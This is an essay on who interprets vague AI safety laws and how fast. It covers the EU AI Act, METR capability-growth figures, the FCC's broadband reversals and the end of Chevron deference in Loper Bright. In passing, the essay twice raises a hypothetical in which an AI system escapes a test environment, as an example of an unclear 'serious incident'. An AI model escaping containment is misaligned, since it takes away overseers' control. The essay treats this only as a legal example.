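# Who interprets vague AI safety rules, and how fast interpretation can change

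## Vague safety rules, their interpreters and the pace of AI

AI safety law is legislation, most of it written since 2023, that aims to reduce the risk of serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The most extensive example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. It requires the companies behind the most capable models to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate "systemic risks", and report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission (the EU's executive) that supervises these companies. California and New York have passed narrower laws. All of these laws use terms that are too vague to settle how they apply in every case. It can be unclear, for example, how large a danger must be to count as systemic, or whether a serious incident has occurred if an AI system escapes from a test environment but damages nothing. Someone has to decide these questions,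 and revisit them when models can do things that the drafters never saw.

An interpretation is a stated decision about what a term in a legal text requires in practice. The first interpreter is the body or company whose reading governs conduct before any court has ruled. The final interpreter, usually the highest court, is the one whose reading binds everyone else. The interpretation lag is the time between the event that makes a new interpretation necessary and the day somebody issues it.

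### Precise rules and open standards

A law can set a numerical threshold, which lawyers call a rule, or use a word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable", which sets an open standard. The AI Act does both. It presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks) poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and elsewhere it calls for "appropriate" measures. AI law also relies on standards in the engineering sense, which are technical documents on how to build or test a product.

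The legal economist Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished rules from standards by when they are given their content. A lawmaker gives a rule its content before anyone acts, while a court or agency gives a standard its content afterwards, when it judges what somebody has already done. Rules usually cost more to write. Standards cost more to apply, because everyone who wants to obey must work out what the words require, and so must whoever judges them later. People are also more likely to comply when they can find out cheaply what the law requires.

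That reasoning favours detailed rules where thousands of people face the same question every day, as drivers do. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, is close to the opposite case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a handful of well-resourced developers in a field that changes fast and that nobody understands well. A detailed rule is of little use when it covers so few companies and each may be doing something different next year. Legislators also have a less respectable reason for choosing vague words. Parties that cannot agree on a number can often agree on "appropriate" and let someone else decide what it means.

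Numerical thresholds go out of date. Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is a proxy for capability, but the relation between the two changes. Better methods produce the same capability with fewer operations, so a dangerous model can fall below the threshold, while cheaper chips push unremarkable models above it. Rules that name a technique may go out of date even faster. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a requirement to fine-tune models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. A legislature that had put this requirement into law in 2023 would have had to amend the law for each technique that replaced or supplemented it. The paper also warns that specific rules encourage box-ticking, where a company runs the listed test and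 gives safety no further thought.

Open standards are attractive because they can apply to new facts without an amendment, but they leave people guessing. A developer under a duty to take "appropriate" security measures cannot be sure that it has done enough until a regulator objects, and the regulator must then prove that the measures fell short of a requirement nobody had specified. The regulator does get some benefit from this, because it can watch what companies do and learn what precautions cost before it sets the requirement. A company that guessed wrong has to rebuild. Companies' guesses probably favor cheaper measures. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, and a company that interprets a vague and expensive duty for itself has every reason to choose an interpretation that costs less to follow.

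Schuett and colleagues advise starting with principles, having regulators and third parties watch closely how developers comply, urgently building up regulatory expertise, and writing more rules over time. They state several assumptions behind this advice. The most important seems to be that regulators are better at assessing whether a company's practice is adequate than at writing a detailed rule for it. They concede that someone who doubts this, or who thinks the companies cannot cope with the uncertainty, should want more rules sooner.

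*Safety cases for frontier AI* suggests how regulators might move from vague rules to precise ones. Developers would have to make a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. Regulators would use these arguments to identify good practice, then turn it into precise rules for later systems of similar capability. These rules would lag behind the frontier by design, so the newest models, whose risks are presumably the least understood, would always fall under vague rules that need interpretation.

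### Interpreters and their instruments

In 1944, the US Supreme Court considered whether the men who sold Hearst's papers as newsboys were "employees" under a federal labour statute, which gave employees the chance to bargain collectively. The National Labor Relations Board, the agency in charge of the statute, had interpreted the word first and decided that they were. The Court had the final say and let the decision stand. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024), the Court reasoned that Congress had assigned the job of defining the word primarily to the agency, which dealt with employment relationships every day. Congress's assignment of that job is called delegation, and the Court's willingness to accept the Board's answer is called deference.

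How far courts should defer to agencies has long been disputed in American law. From 1984 to 2024, Chevron deference required federal courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Courts now decide such questions for themselves, but the Congressional Research Service notes that a judge may still find that Congress gave an agency discretion. The judge then checks that the agency stayed within that discretion and reasoned properly. In the EU, the final interpreter is the Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

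Each interpreter works with its own instruments. The times in the table are rough orders of magnitude, and politics can stretch any of them.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Usual time to make or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Legislature | Everyone it covers, and the agencies and courts that apply it | Years |
| Binding regulation (in the EU, sometimes a delegated act) | Agency or European Commission, under a delegation | Everyone it covers, within the limits of the delegation | Many months to several years |
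| Technical standard | Standards body | Nobody by itself; a statute can reward those who follow it | Usually years |
| Guidance | Agency or European Commission | Not the public; it signals how the authority will act | Weeks to more than a year |
| Safety framework | AI company | The company, by its own promise, unless a statute makes the promise enforceable | Days to months |
| Individual decision | Agency | The company it addresses | Weeks to years |
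| Judgment | Court | The parties, and later cases where precedent applies | Months to years, longer with appeals |

The more binding an interpretation is, the longer it generally takes to change. A company can revise its safety framework, the published document that lists which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do about them, as soon as its managers agree. A legislature can settle the meaning of a disputed word permanently by redefining it, but few legislatures revisit the same statute every year. Guidance is quick to issue largely because it isn't binding, which also makes it hard to challenge. A court may decline to hear a complaint about a document with no legal effect, and a company that disagrees then has to ignore the guidance and wait for an enforcement case. Most companies will probably follow the guidance in the meantime, so it can in effect govern an industry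 for years.

The EU has added two hybrids, harmonised standards and codes of practice. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply. Codes of practice under the AI Act are voluntary and list measures that model providers can use to show they comply.

### What makes an interpretation acceptable

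Because these arrangements differ so much, we need to ask the same questions about each: who interprets the rules first, who has the final say, how long a change takes, whom the interpreter hears before deciding, and how someone who disagrees can challenge the result.

Only the question about time can be answered with a number. The others concern legitimacy, which here means whatever gives people who dislike an interpretation a reason to accept it. The first requirement is legal authority, meaning that a law must have empowered the interpreter to decide the question. Participation means that the people affected could comment before the decision, and they should include more than companies with large legal teams. The interpreter should state its reasons. Predictability means that a company can plan around an interpretation and will not be penalized for violating one that nobody had announced.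 Review means that an independent body, normally a court, can correct a mistake.

Most of these take time. Consultation takes weeks or months, the written reasons have to address the objections raised, and the prospect of review makes officials write defensively. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, gives an extreme example. American regulators recently took three years to change one number in the national air-quality standard for fine particles. They had to process 700,000 comments and published a 200-page preamble, although the statute requires a "concise general statement".

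Caputo argues more broadly that governments need expertise to handle complicated technology, but that this expertise makes their decisions hard for courts, legislators and the public to follow. American law responded by demanding records, reasons and disclosure. Each demand made particular decisions easier to review, but together they made the whole system slower and harder to understand. Caputo calls instead for "scrutability", which means that outsiders can see why an official body made a decision and who was responsible for it. If this is right, speed and legitimacy conflict less than they seem to, and a short, clearly reasoned interpretation from an identifiable author might be both faster and more legitimate than the 200 pages. Review would still be needed, though. Caputo quotes the legal scholar Louis Jaffe, who in 1965 called judicial review the necessary condition, "psychologically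 if not logically", of legitimate administrative power.

### How fast the technology moves

Whether three years is too long depends on how far AI advances in that time. One widely used measure of AI progress is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. A horizon of two hours means that the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The two hours refer to the expert's working time, and models are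 typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then over *t* months it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). In 2025, the European Commission took 87 days to get from opening a consultation on its guidelines for general-purpose models to publishing them. In that time, about 2.9 months or 0.8 of a doubling, the horizon grows by a factor of about 1.7. The air-quality revision took three years, enough time for ten doublings, or growth by a factor of 1,024.

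The answer for a long procedure depends heavily on the doubling time. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time at 196 days over its whole record and 131 days for models released since 2023.

| Doubling time | Growth in 87 days | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (Kinniment and colleagues) | 1.7 times | 1,024 times |
| 131 days (METR, since 2023) | 1.6 times | about 330 times |
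| 196 days (METR, whole record) | 1.4 times | about 48 times |

On any of these figures, an authority that finishes in 87 days is regulating roughly the technology it consulted about. If it takes three years, it will be regulating a different technology and cannot predict how different. The authority also needs time to notice a change before the procedure begins. If that takes a year and the procedure takes 87 days, the total lag is nearly fifteen months. At the latest pace, the horizon grows about seventeenfold in that time.

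The trend has held up reasonably well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human completion times through the calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons of individual models were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

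Long extrapolations are harder to interpret. Ten doublings from 27 hours would give a horizon of nearly fourteen working years, and it is not clear what that would mean. In a January note by one of the original study's main authors, METR (2026) pointed out that its tasks were all self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months require collaboration. It said there was "no right answer" to whether a three-year horizon would mean replacing a person who has a manager's feedback or one who works alone.

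People also disagree about how much of the trend carries over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's was growing more slowly than the extrapolations predict. Models did less well on the tasks in METR's November update that call for judgment, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

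These figures do not measure risk. A model may be harmless in a well-guarded setting despite a long horizon in software, and a poisoner may still get the missing step from a model with a short one. Capability also varies by type of task. The January note put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

How often a rule needs changing depends on what the rule assumes, so it can't be worked out from the doubling time either. A duty to report a serious incident within a fixed number of days can still work after the horizon has grown a thousandfold, although the meaning of "serious incident" may need to change. A safeguard that assumes a person will read each action before the system takes it could fail with a single release, even in a quarter when the horizon hardly changed.

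## Broadband and the years of Chevron deference

American communications law ran into this difficulty with broadband. In 1996, when most people who went online at home used dial-up, Congress sorted communications services into two categories. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, then had to decide which category broadband belonged in. It ruled on cable broadband in 2002 and reversed its reading in 2015, 2017 and 2024, while Congress left the definitions unchanged. The deference doctrines let the courts accept the first three readings, even though the second contradicted the other two.

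### Skidmore, Chevron and Mead

In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), the Supreme Court held that an agency's reading of a statute deserves only as much weight as its reasoning justifies. A judge considers how thoroughly the agency examined the question, whether it has been consistent, and what it knows about the subject. Bullock (2024) wrote in *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* that this is "not really deference at all", because the judge still picks whichever reading seems best. An agency that changes its reading starts at a disadvantage under *Skidmore*, because judges give more weight to consistent readings.

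*Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) gave agencies much more deference. The dispute arose after a change of government, when the Environmental Protection Agency under President Reagan read "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act more leniently than it had under President Carter (Dorf, 2020, *Justice Thomas Was Right Before and Wrong Now*). The Court upheld the new reading and set out a two-step test for judges. At step one, the judge asks whether Congress directly addressed the precise question. If it did, the agency and the court must follow Congress. If the statute is silent or ambiguous, the judge must, at step two, accept the agency's reading if it is reasonable, even if the judge would have chosen another.

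Bullock gives the example of a statute that let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors". The department applied its standards to motors of up to 3 horsepower, and manufacturers objected that motors of 1 to 3 horsepower were too powerful to count as small. The court found the word ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so the department won. Without Chevron, the court would have had to decide for itself which motors counted as small.

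*United States v. Mead* (2001) limited *Chevron* deference to cases where Congress had given the agency power to make rules with the force of law and the agency had used that power. Scholars later called this check "step zero", according to Ballotpedia's *Chevron deference (doctrine)*. Agencies usually passed it if they had held formal hearings, or had published a proposal and taken comments. An interpretation in a letter or an informal guidance document generally got only *Skidmore* weight. An agency that wanted courts to defer to its interpretation therefore usually had to use a slower procedure.

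### Dial-up, cable and the 2002 order

Under the 1996 definitions, an "information service" offers customers a capability for storing, processing, retrieving or otherwise handling information. A "telecommunications service", such as ordinary telephone service, carries information of the user's choosing between points the user picks, "without change in the form or content". Telecommunications companies are common carriers and must charge reasonable and nondiscriminatory rates, let other carriers connect to their networks, and pay into a fund that supports universal access. Providers of information services do not have these duties.

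Dial-up fitted the scheme well because the telephone company carried the call and a separate company usually provided the internet access. In 1998 the FCC classified internet access as an information service. That year it also classified DSL, a faster way of sending data over telephone lines, as a telecommunications service. No commenter objected to the DSL decision.

Cable broadband combined the two, since the cable company owned the wire and also provided the access. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Brand X*, reproduced by FindLaw, the FCC opened a proceeding in September 2000 and ruled 18 months later, in March 2002, that cable broadband was a single integrated information service. This is the clearest case in the dispute of an interpretation prompted by new technology, because the FCC had to fit a new kind of product into the statute. Between 2005 and 2007 it extended the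 same reading to broadband over telephone lines, power lines and wireless networks.

### How Brand X let agencies replace a court's reading

Opponents challenged the 2002 order, and a lottery sent the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. That court had already decided, in a case about the city of Portland, that cable broadband included a telecommunications service. In 2003, it followed that precedent and rejected the FCC's reading.

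The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2005, in *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X Internet Services*. Everyone agreed that cable companies used telecommunications to deliver internet access, but the justices disagreed about whether the companies also "offered" telecommunications to customers. Justice Thomas, writing for a majority of six, compared the companies to a car dealer, who offers cars and would not normally claim to offer engines. Justice Scalia, in dissent, thought they were more like a pizzeria that offers delivery along with the pizza. Thomas concluded that the word was ambiguous and that the FCC, rather than "warring analogies", should therefore set the policy.

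On the Portland precedent, the Court held that a court's earlier reading blocks an agency only if the court had found the statute unambiguous. If the court had chosen what it thought was the best of several possible readings, the agency could later adopt a different one, and courts would have to accept it if it was reasonable. Thomas argued that any other rule would make the outcome depend on whether the court or the agency had interpreted the statute first. It would also "ossify" the law, because agencies could never revise an unwise judicial reading. Scalia objected that executive officials could now reverse judges. Thomas replied that the court's earlier decision had not been wrong, because the agency was the authoritative interpreter of an ambiguous statute, as a state's courts are of state law.

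An agency could also replace its own readings. The majority held that inconsistency was no reason to refuse Chevron deference, although a court could strike down a change that the agency failed to explain. As long as a statute was ambiguous and the agency's reading was reasonable, the agency was in practice the first and final interpreter and could update the law without Congress.

Even so, the Supreme Court did not rule until four years and nine months after the FCC opened its proceeding. The FCC's own work took less than a third of that time.

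### Three reversals

The later fights were about net neutrality, the principle that broadband companies should not block, slow or favor particular websites. The FCC first tried to enforce it without reclassifying broadband. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many challenges to federal agencies, rejected those attempts in 2010 and 2014. In the second case, it held that the FCC could impose such rules only on common carriers. As the Congressional Research Service's *Net Neutrality Law* (2022) explains, the FCC's power to adopt the rules therefore depended on how it classified broadband. In 2015, the agency moved broadband into the telecommunications category.

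A Republican-led FCC repealed the 2015 rules in 2017 (Washington Examiner), though court opinions date the repeal order to 2018, when it was published. The D.C. Circuit had upheld the 2015 order under Chevron, and it then upheld the opposite reading under Chevron too. The FCC adopted its next reversal on April 25, 2024 (FCC, 2024).

| FCC order | Classification of broadband | Time since the previous change | Court ruling |
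|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 (cable) | Information service | First ruling on cable | Upheld by the Supreme Court, June 2005 |
| 2015 | Telecommunications service | About 13 years | Upheld by the D.C. Circuit, 2016 |
| 2017 | Information service | Less than 3 years | Upheld by the D.C. Circuit, 2019 |
| April 2024 | Telecommunications service | More than 6 years | Set aside by the Sixth Circuit, January 2025 |

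The FCC gave technological reasons for reclassifying broadband. In 2024 it argued that customers now saw their provider mainly as a conduit to other companies' services, such as Netflix or Google, and it may well have been right. But broadband remained the same kind of service between 2015 and 2017, while the presidency changed hands. The 2024 order also followed an election, but the FCC did not adopt it until President Biden had been in office for 39 months.

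The 2015 order is harder to classify. It came in the seventh year of the Obama administration, after the D.C. Circuit had ruled out the alternatives, so a court defeat explains its timing better than an election does. But the policy still depended on who ran the agency, since commissioners who opposed net neutrality could have accepted the defeat.

These reversals changed less in practice than the table suggests. Chief Judge Sutton of the Sixth Circuit calculated that the information-service reading had been in place for all but three of the previous 28 years. In its 2024 order, the FCC also waived most common-carrier duties, including rate regulation, so companies were mostly fighting over net neutrality rather than the full set of rules written for telephone monopolies.

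### The Sixth Circuit's answer

Nine weeks after the FCC adopted the 2024 order, the Supreme Court overruled Chevron in *Loper Bright*, holding that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. Broadband companies had challenged the order in several courts, and a judicial panel sent the combined cases to the Sixth Circuit. The court suspended the order in August 2024, and the order never took effect, according to Perkins Coie. On January 2, 2025, a little over eight months after the FCC adopted the order, the court set it aside.

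The Sixth Circuit decided *In re MCP No. 185* (2025) largely on the meaning of the phrase "offering of a capability". The judges consulted dictionaries from the 1990s and concluded that a broadband company provides an information service if it enables customers to retrieve information, even when somebody else stores it. The FCC replied that telephone companies would then provide information services too, because a caller retrieves information from the person who answers. The judges answered that the statute means information in some recorded form, such as data on a computer. They reasoned that a friend's thought doesn't count until the friend says it, and that the telephone company only transmits the sound.

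*Brand X* did not decide the case, although the Supreme Court had approved the same reading there. *Loper Bright* preserved earlier rulings that "specific agency actions" were lawful, and *Brand X* had approved only the 2002 order. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* describes the result as a blank slate. The Sixth Circuit acknowledged the FCC's significant expertise in a complicated field, but held that expertise could not override the plain meaning of the text. It also welcomed the chance to settle the matter: "Applying *Loper Bright* means we can end the FCC's vacillations."

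The part of the ruling on mobile broadband may matter more for other fast-moving technologies. A 1993 provision made common-carrier duties depend on whether a mobile service connects with "the public switched network", and it required the FCC to define that term by regulation. In 2015 and again in 2024, the FCC extended its definition from telephone numbers to internet addresses, arguing that apps such as Skype had joined the two networks. The Sixth Circuit rejected this change, even though Congress's express delegation of the definition seemed to support it. The court held that the term had meant the telephone network when Congress adopted it, and that nothing in the statute let the FCC change that meaning to adapt to new technology.

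The ruling left state net neutrality laws in force, as Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* noted. Companies got a settled federal classification but no single national rule.

### How often agencies won

One dispute can't show how much deference mattered in general. In *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, Barnett and Walker (2017) searched for all published federal appeals court decisions from 2003 to 2013 that cited Chevron, and found 1,327 relevant ones, which reviewed 1,558 agency interpretations of statutes. Agencies won 71% of the time overall, but the rate varied greatly with the standard the court applied. Barnett and Walker compared their results with an earlier study of the Supreme Court by William Eskridge and Lauren Baer.

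| Standard applied | Agency win rate, appeals courts | Number of interpretations | Agency win rate, Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chevron | 77.4% | 1,166 | 76.2% |
| Skidmore | 56.0% | 168 | 73.5% |
| No deference | 38.5% | 117 | 66.0% |

In the remaining 107 cases the appeals courts declined to choose a standard, and agencies won 66.4% of them.

Nearly all of the advantage came at step two. When appeals courts found a statute ambiguous and then asked whether the agency's reading was reasonable, agencies won 93.8% of the time. When the courts stopped at step one, agencies won 39% of the time, about the same as with no deference. Lawyers on both sides therefore had a strong reason to argue over whether a statute was ambiguous.

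Barnett and Walker are careful not to read the gap between 77% and 38% as the effect of deference. Judges may have chosen Chevron when they already agreed with the agency. The sample also leaves out decisions that applied Skidmore or no deference without citing Chevron, and agencies may have done better in those. They checked 55 decisions that cited only Skidmore and found a win rate of 60%, which supports the table's Skidmore figure but doesn't test the figure for no deference. Other kinds of selection could hide an effect. Companies that expected to lose under Chevron often didn't sue, and a survey of 128 agency officials found some support for the idea that agencies adopt bolder readings when they expect deference.

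A newer and much larger study, *Deference Realities* (2026), points the other way. It used language models, trained on cases labelled by legal experts, to classify outcomes in about 500,000 published decisions going back to 1875. It found no consistent association between the deference doctrine in force and how often agencies won, and the trend did not change substantially when Chevron arrived in 1984. The article suggests that judges have too little time to examine most agency decisions from scratch, so they tend to defer whatever the doctrine. When they care strongly about a case, they can usually avoid deferring, for instance by declaring the statute clear at step one.

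Both findings could be right. Barnett and Walker compared cases within one period, and judges in those cases may have chosen the standard that suited the outcome they wanted. *Deference Realities* compared whole periods, and if agencies took more risks after 1984, their win rate could have stayed level even though deference was helping them. The article acknowledges this problem and tries to bound its size. Win rates are in any case a poor measure of how fast interpretations can change. The D.C. Circuit's broadband rulings of 2016 and 2019 both count as agency wins, although the FCC won them with opposite readings of the same words.

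### Was Chevron worth keeping?

Justice Kagan's dissent in *Loper Bright* gives the main defense of *Chevron* deference: Congress cannot write complete statutes, and it would usually prefer that agencies fill the gaps because they understand the subject and judges generally don't. Bullock adds that this argument is strongest for technologies that change quickly and behave unexpectedly, as AI does. The 2002 order supports the argument. Whether the wire and the internet access form one product depends partly on how the equipment works, and the FCC was better placed to judge that than the Supreme Court. Expertise does much less to explain why the FCC reached opposite conclusions about much the same technology in 2017 and 2024.

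Chevron deference was also supposed to make interpretation uniform nationwide, since courts in different regions would all defer to one agency. In *Brand X*, it prevented the Ninth Circuit's reading from prevailing over the FCC's. But the appeals courts applied the doctrine unevenly. The Congressional Research Service, using Barnett and Walker's data, reports that the D.C. Circuit used Chevron in about 89% of cases on agency interpretations and the Sixth Circuit in 61%.

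The defense of Chevron based on political accountability is more awkward, because it relies on the same policy reversals that critics most object to. Kagan wrote that "Agencies report to a President, who in turn answers to the public". On this view, voters who disliked the FCC's policy in 2016 could elect someone who would change it, and that is roughly what happened. Justice Gorsuch described such reversals as "constant uncertainty and convulsive change" under a statute that had stayed the same. A company that planned a network in 2014 would have faced three reclassifications in the next ten years. Dorf thinks Thomas's opinion in *Brand X* was right, but Thomas himself eventually turned against it, writing in 2020 that it had brought the Court to "the precipice of administrative absolutism", as Courthouse News reported.

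Much of this disagreement is about whether an ambiguous statute has a best reading. Kagan thought some statutes leave a real choice open, and if so, it is hard to see why an unelected judge should make that choice permanently. If there is always a best reading, the D.C. Circuit must have upheld a wrong one in either 2016 or 2019. The broadband record gives each side some support. The 1996 definitions plainly did not anticipate cable modems, but nothing about cable modems required three reversals. *Brand X* required agencies only to explain a change of reading, which a new administration can nearly always do. The result might have been steadier if the decision had required them to point to changed facts before abandoning a settled reading.

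## Loper Bright and the end of Chevron deference

The Supreme Court adopted a more drastic remedy for these reversals on June 28, 2024, when it overruled *Chevron*. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), held that judges must find the best reading of a statute themselves and may not accept an agency's reading merely because the text is ambiguous. But if Congress has left a choice to an agency, courts must respect that delegation. An agency's power to keep a safety rule up to date now depends mostly on whether judges think Congress gave it that choice.

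### The herring dispute

Federal fisheries law, which dates from 1976, allows the National Marine Fisheries Service to put observers on fishing boats to collect data. Foreign vessels must pay for their observers, and so must boats in certain quota programs and in the North Pacific, though Congress capped the fees for these last two groups at 2 or 3 percent of the value of the catch. Congress did not mention Atlantic herring boats, and the agency at one point paid for their observers itself. In 2020 it adopted a rule that aimed to have observers on half of the trips by certain herring boats. Owners had to pay for any required observer that the government did not fund. The agency estimated that an observer could cost $710 a day and cut an owner's annual returns by as much as 20 percent.

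Several family fishing businesses sued in February 2020. The D.C. Circuit did not find the statute "wholly unambiguous", so it accepted the agency's reading as reasonable. The dissenting judge thought Congress had ruled out charging other boats when it named the ones that had to pay. A second group of companies lost in the First Circuit. The Supreme Court agreed to consider only whether to keep *Chevron*. More than four years after the first suit, it overruled *Chevron* and sent both cases back without deciding who should pay for the observers.

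### Section 706 and the single best reading

Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Under section 706, the reviewing court "shall decide all relevant questions of law". The section also requires courts to accept an agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, and its policy choices if they are not arbitrary. It has no such requirement for an agency's reading of the law, so Roberts inferred that Congress wanted judges to decide legal questions independently.

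Justice Kagan, in dissent, found the text much less clear than the majority did. She noted that section 706 does not tell courts to review agencies' legal readings from scratch, although Congress mentioned that standard elsewhere in the section. In her view, a judge who decides whether an agency's reading is reasonable is still deciding a question of law. She also pointed to a 1944 case about newsboys, in which the Court deferred to the labor board on the meaning of "employee". Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act two years later, and both sides agreed that section 706 restated the existing law on judicial review.

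Roberts answered that the labor board had only applied a broad term to particular facts. Kagan replied that applying a term to facts is mostly how anyone works out what it means. The exchange matters for AI because many disputes would depend on both the facts and the meaning of the words, such as whether a model's escape from a test environment is a "serious incident." The law on such disputes remains unsettled. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *American Gas Association v. Department of Energy* describes a petition on whether courts may defer when an agency applies a statute to undisputed facts. In June 2026, the Supreme Court vacated the lower court's ruling because the government had conceded an error, and it left the question for another case.

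The justices also disagreed about what Congress intends when it leaves a gap in a statute. Under *Chevron*, courts presumed that Congress wanted the agency to fill it. Roberts called this presumption a fiction, since many ambiguities are accidental and so don't give the agency any power. Kagan thought it a good guess, because she could find only two statutes in forty years that told courts not to apply *Chevron*. For AI, this disagreement matters mainly for developments that nobody foresaw. When legislators write "appropriate" because they cannot agree on a number, they leave the choice open on purpose, and Roberts's approach can let the agency make it. If they never imagined a capability, a court now decides how the statute applies to it, where *Chevron* would have let the agency decide.

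Roberts held that every statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress enacted it, and that if an agency's reading "is not the best, it is not permissible". *Brand X* had allowed the FCC to switch between reasonable readings of the 1996 definitions. Under *Loper Bright*, if the best reading of an old text suits a new technology badly, only Congress can fix the mismatch.

A fixed meaning can still cover new things, depending on how abstractly the judge states it. If "vehicle" in a 1930 statute meant any machine that carries people along roads, it covers electric cars, but not if it meant the petrol-driven machines that people then had in mind. In the mobile broadband ruling, the Sixth Circuit stated the original meaning of "the public switched network" narrowly, so the phrase still meant a telephone network.

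Kagan doubted that Congress had fixed any such meaning in many of the cases that courts see. One of her examples was a statute that required the "substantial restoration" of natural quiet in the Grand Canyon. Someone has to decide how many flights that allows, and dictionaries don't help. Another was the question of when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under the law on biological drugs. Roberts had written that agencies have no special competence in resolving ambiguities and that courts do, a claim Kagan called "malarkey". He had also written that judges can learn the technical background from the parties.

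Kagan has the stronger argument where the question is really one of science or policy. But Roberts could answer some of her examples by treating them as choices that Congress left to the agency. "Substantial restoration" looks like one of these, though the amino acid example is harder to answer.

Near the end of her dissent, Kagan listed subjects on which she expected courts to take a commanding role, including climate, health care and AI. On AI, she asked, "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?" Bullock reported that she had raised the same worry at the oral argument in January 2024. Kagan was making a prediction, since no AI rule was before the Court.

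### Earlier rulings

Roberts tried to limit the disruption by keeping earlier decisions that upheld specific agency actions under *Chevron* binding. To overturn one, a challenger needs a "special justification" beyond the fact that the court deferred. Kagan thought that a motivated court would always find one. She also noted that the rule protects only interpretations that a court had already upheld. A reading that nobody challenged has no protection, even if companies have relied on it for decades.

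Some agency readings accepted under *Chevron* have survived reconsideration. Shortly before *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron*, the D.C. Circuit accepted the federal energy regulator's reading of a power-market statute as "reasonable". The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group that supports *Loper Bright*, reported that the court reconsidered the case in September 2025 and upheld the same reading as "the best view of the statute". Some judges who called an agency's reading reasonable under *Chevron* may also have thought it was correct.

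### What agencies can still decide

Agencies keep their authority over facts and policy, since section 706 requires courts to defer on both. Their legal interpretations also keep *Skidmore* weight, which depends on how persuasive the interpretations are. Roberts added that an agency's reading may be especially useful if the agency adopted it around the time the statute was enacted and has held it since. This suits AI poorly, because an agency that interprets an AI statute early and never revisits it will get more respect than one that revises its reading as models change. An agency can partly offset this disadvantage by tying a new reading to new evidence, because courts may find a reading especially informative when it rests on facts within the agency's expertise.

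Courts also still defer, within limits, to agencies' readings of their own regulations. The Supreme Court kept that practice in 2019 and did not overrule it in *Loper Bright*. If a valid regulation contains an open term, the agency can therefore adjust the term's meaning without going back to the statute.

Delegation matters more than any of these. Roberts wrote that the best reading of a statute may be that the agency has discretion. Congress can tell an agency to define a particular term or to "fill up the details" of a scheme. It can also let the agency regulate within limits set by a word that "leaves agencies with flexibility", such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". In each case, the judge decides where the discretion ends and checks that the agency reasoned properly within it. The agency does not have to show that its answer is the best one.

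Such words are common in safety law, so the passage could preserve much of what *Chevron* allowed. One of Roberts's examples is a nuclear safety statute that requires companies to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of defects that could create "a substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations which the Commission shall promulgate". An AI statute could similarly let an agency define "serious incident" and change the definition when models began to cause new kinds of incidents.

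A flexible word probably has this effect only if it is addressed to the agency. If Congress merely orders developers to take "reasonable" precautions and lets an agency sue those who don't, a judge may well conclude that courts should decide what is reasonable. A panelist quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* said that even a general grant of rulemaking power brings deference only if it also gives the agency some discretion.

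The Supreme Court has since upheld one agency's use of discretion and rejected another's. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), it gave an agency wide latitude to decide how much to cover in an environmental report on a proposed railway. A year later, the Sentencing Commission lost even though Congress had expressly told it to describe the disputed term. That term comes from a 1984 statute that lets judges shorten a prisoner's sentence for "extraordinary and compelling" reasons. In 2018, Congress reduced certain mandatory sentences, but not for people already serving them. In 2023, the Commission added some unusually long sentences to its list of such reasons, which let judges consider the 2018 change.

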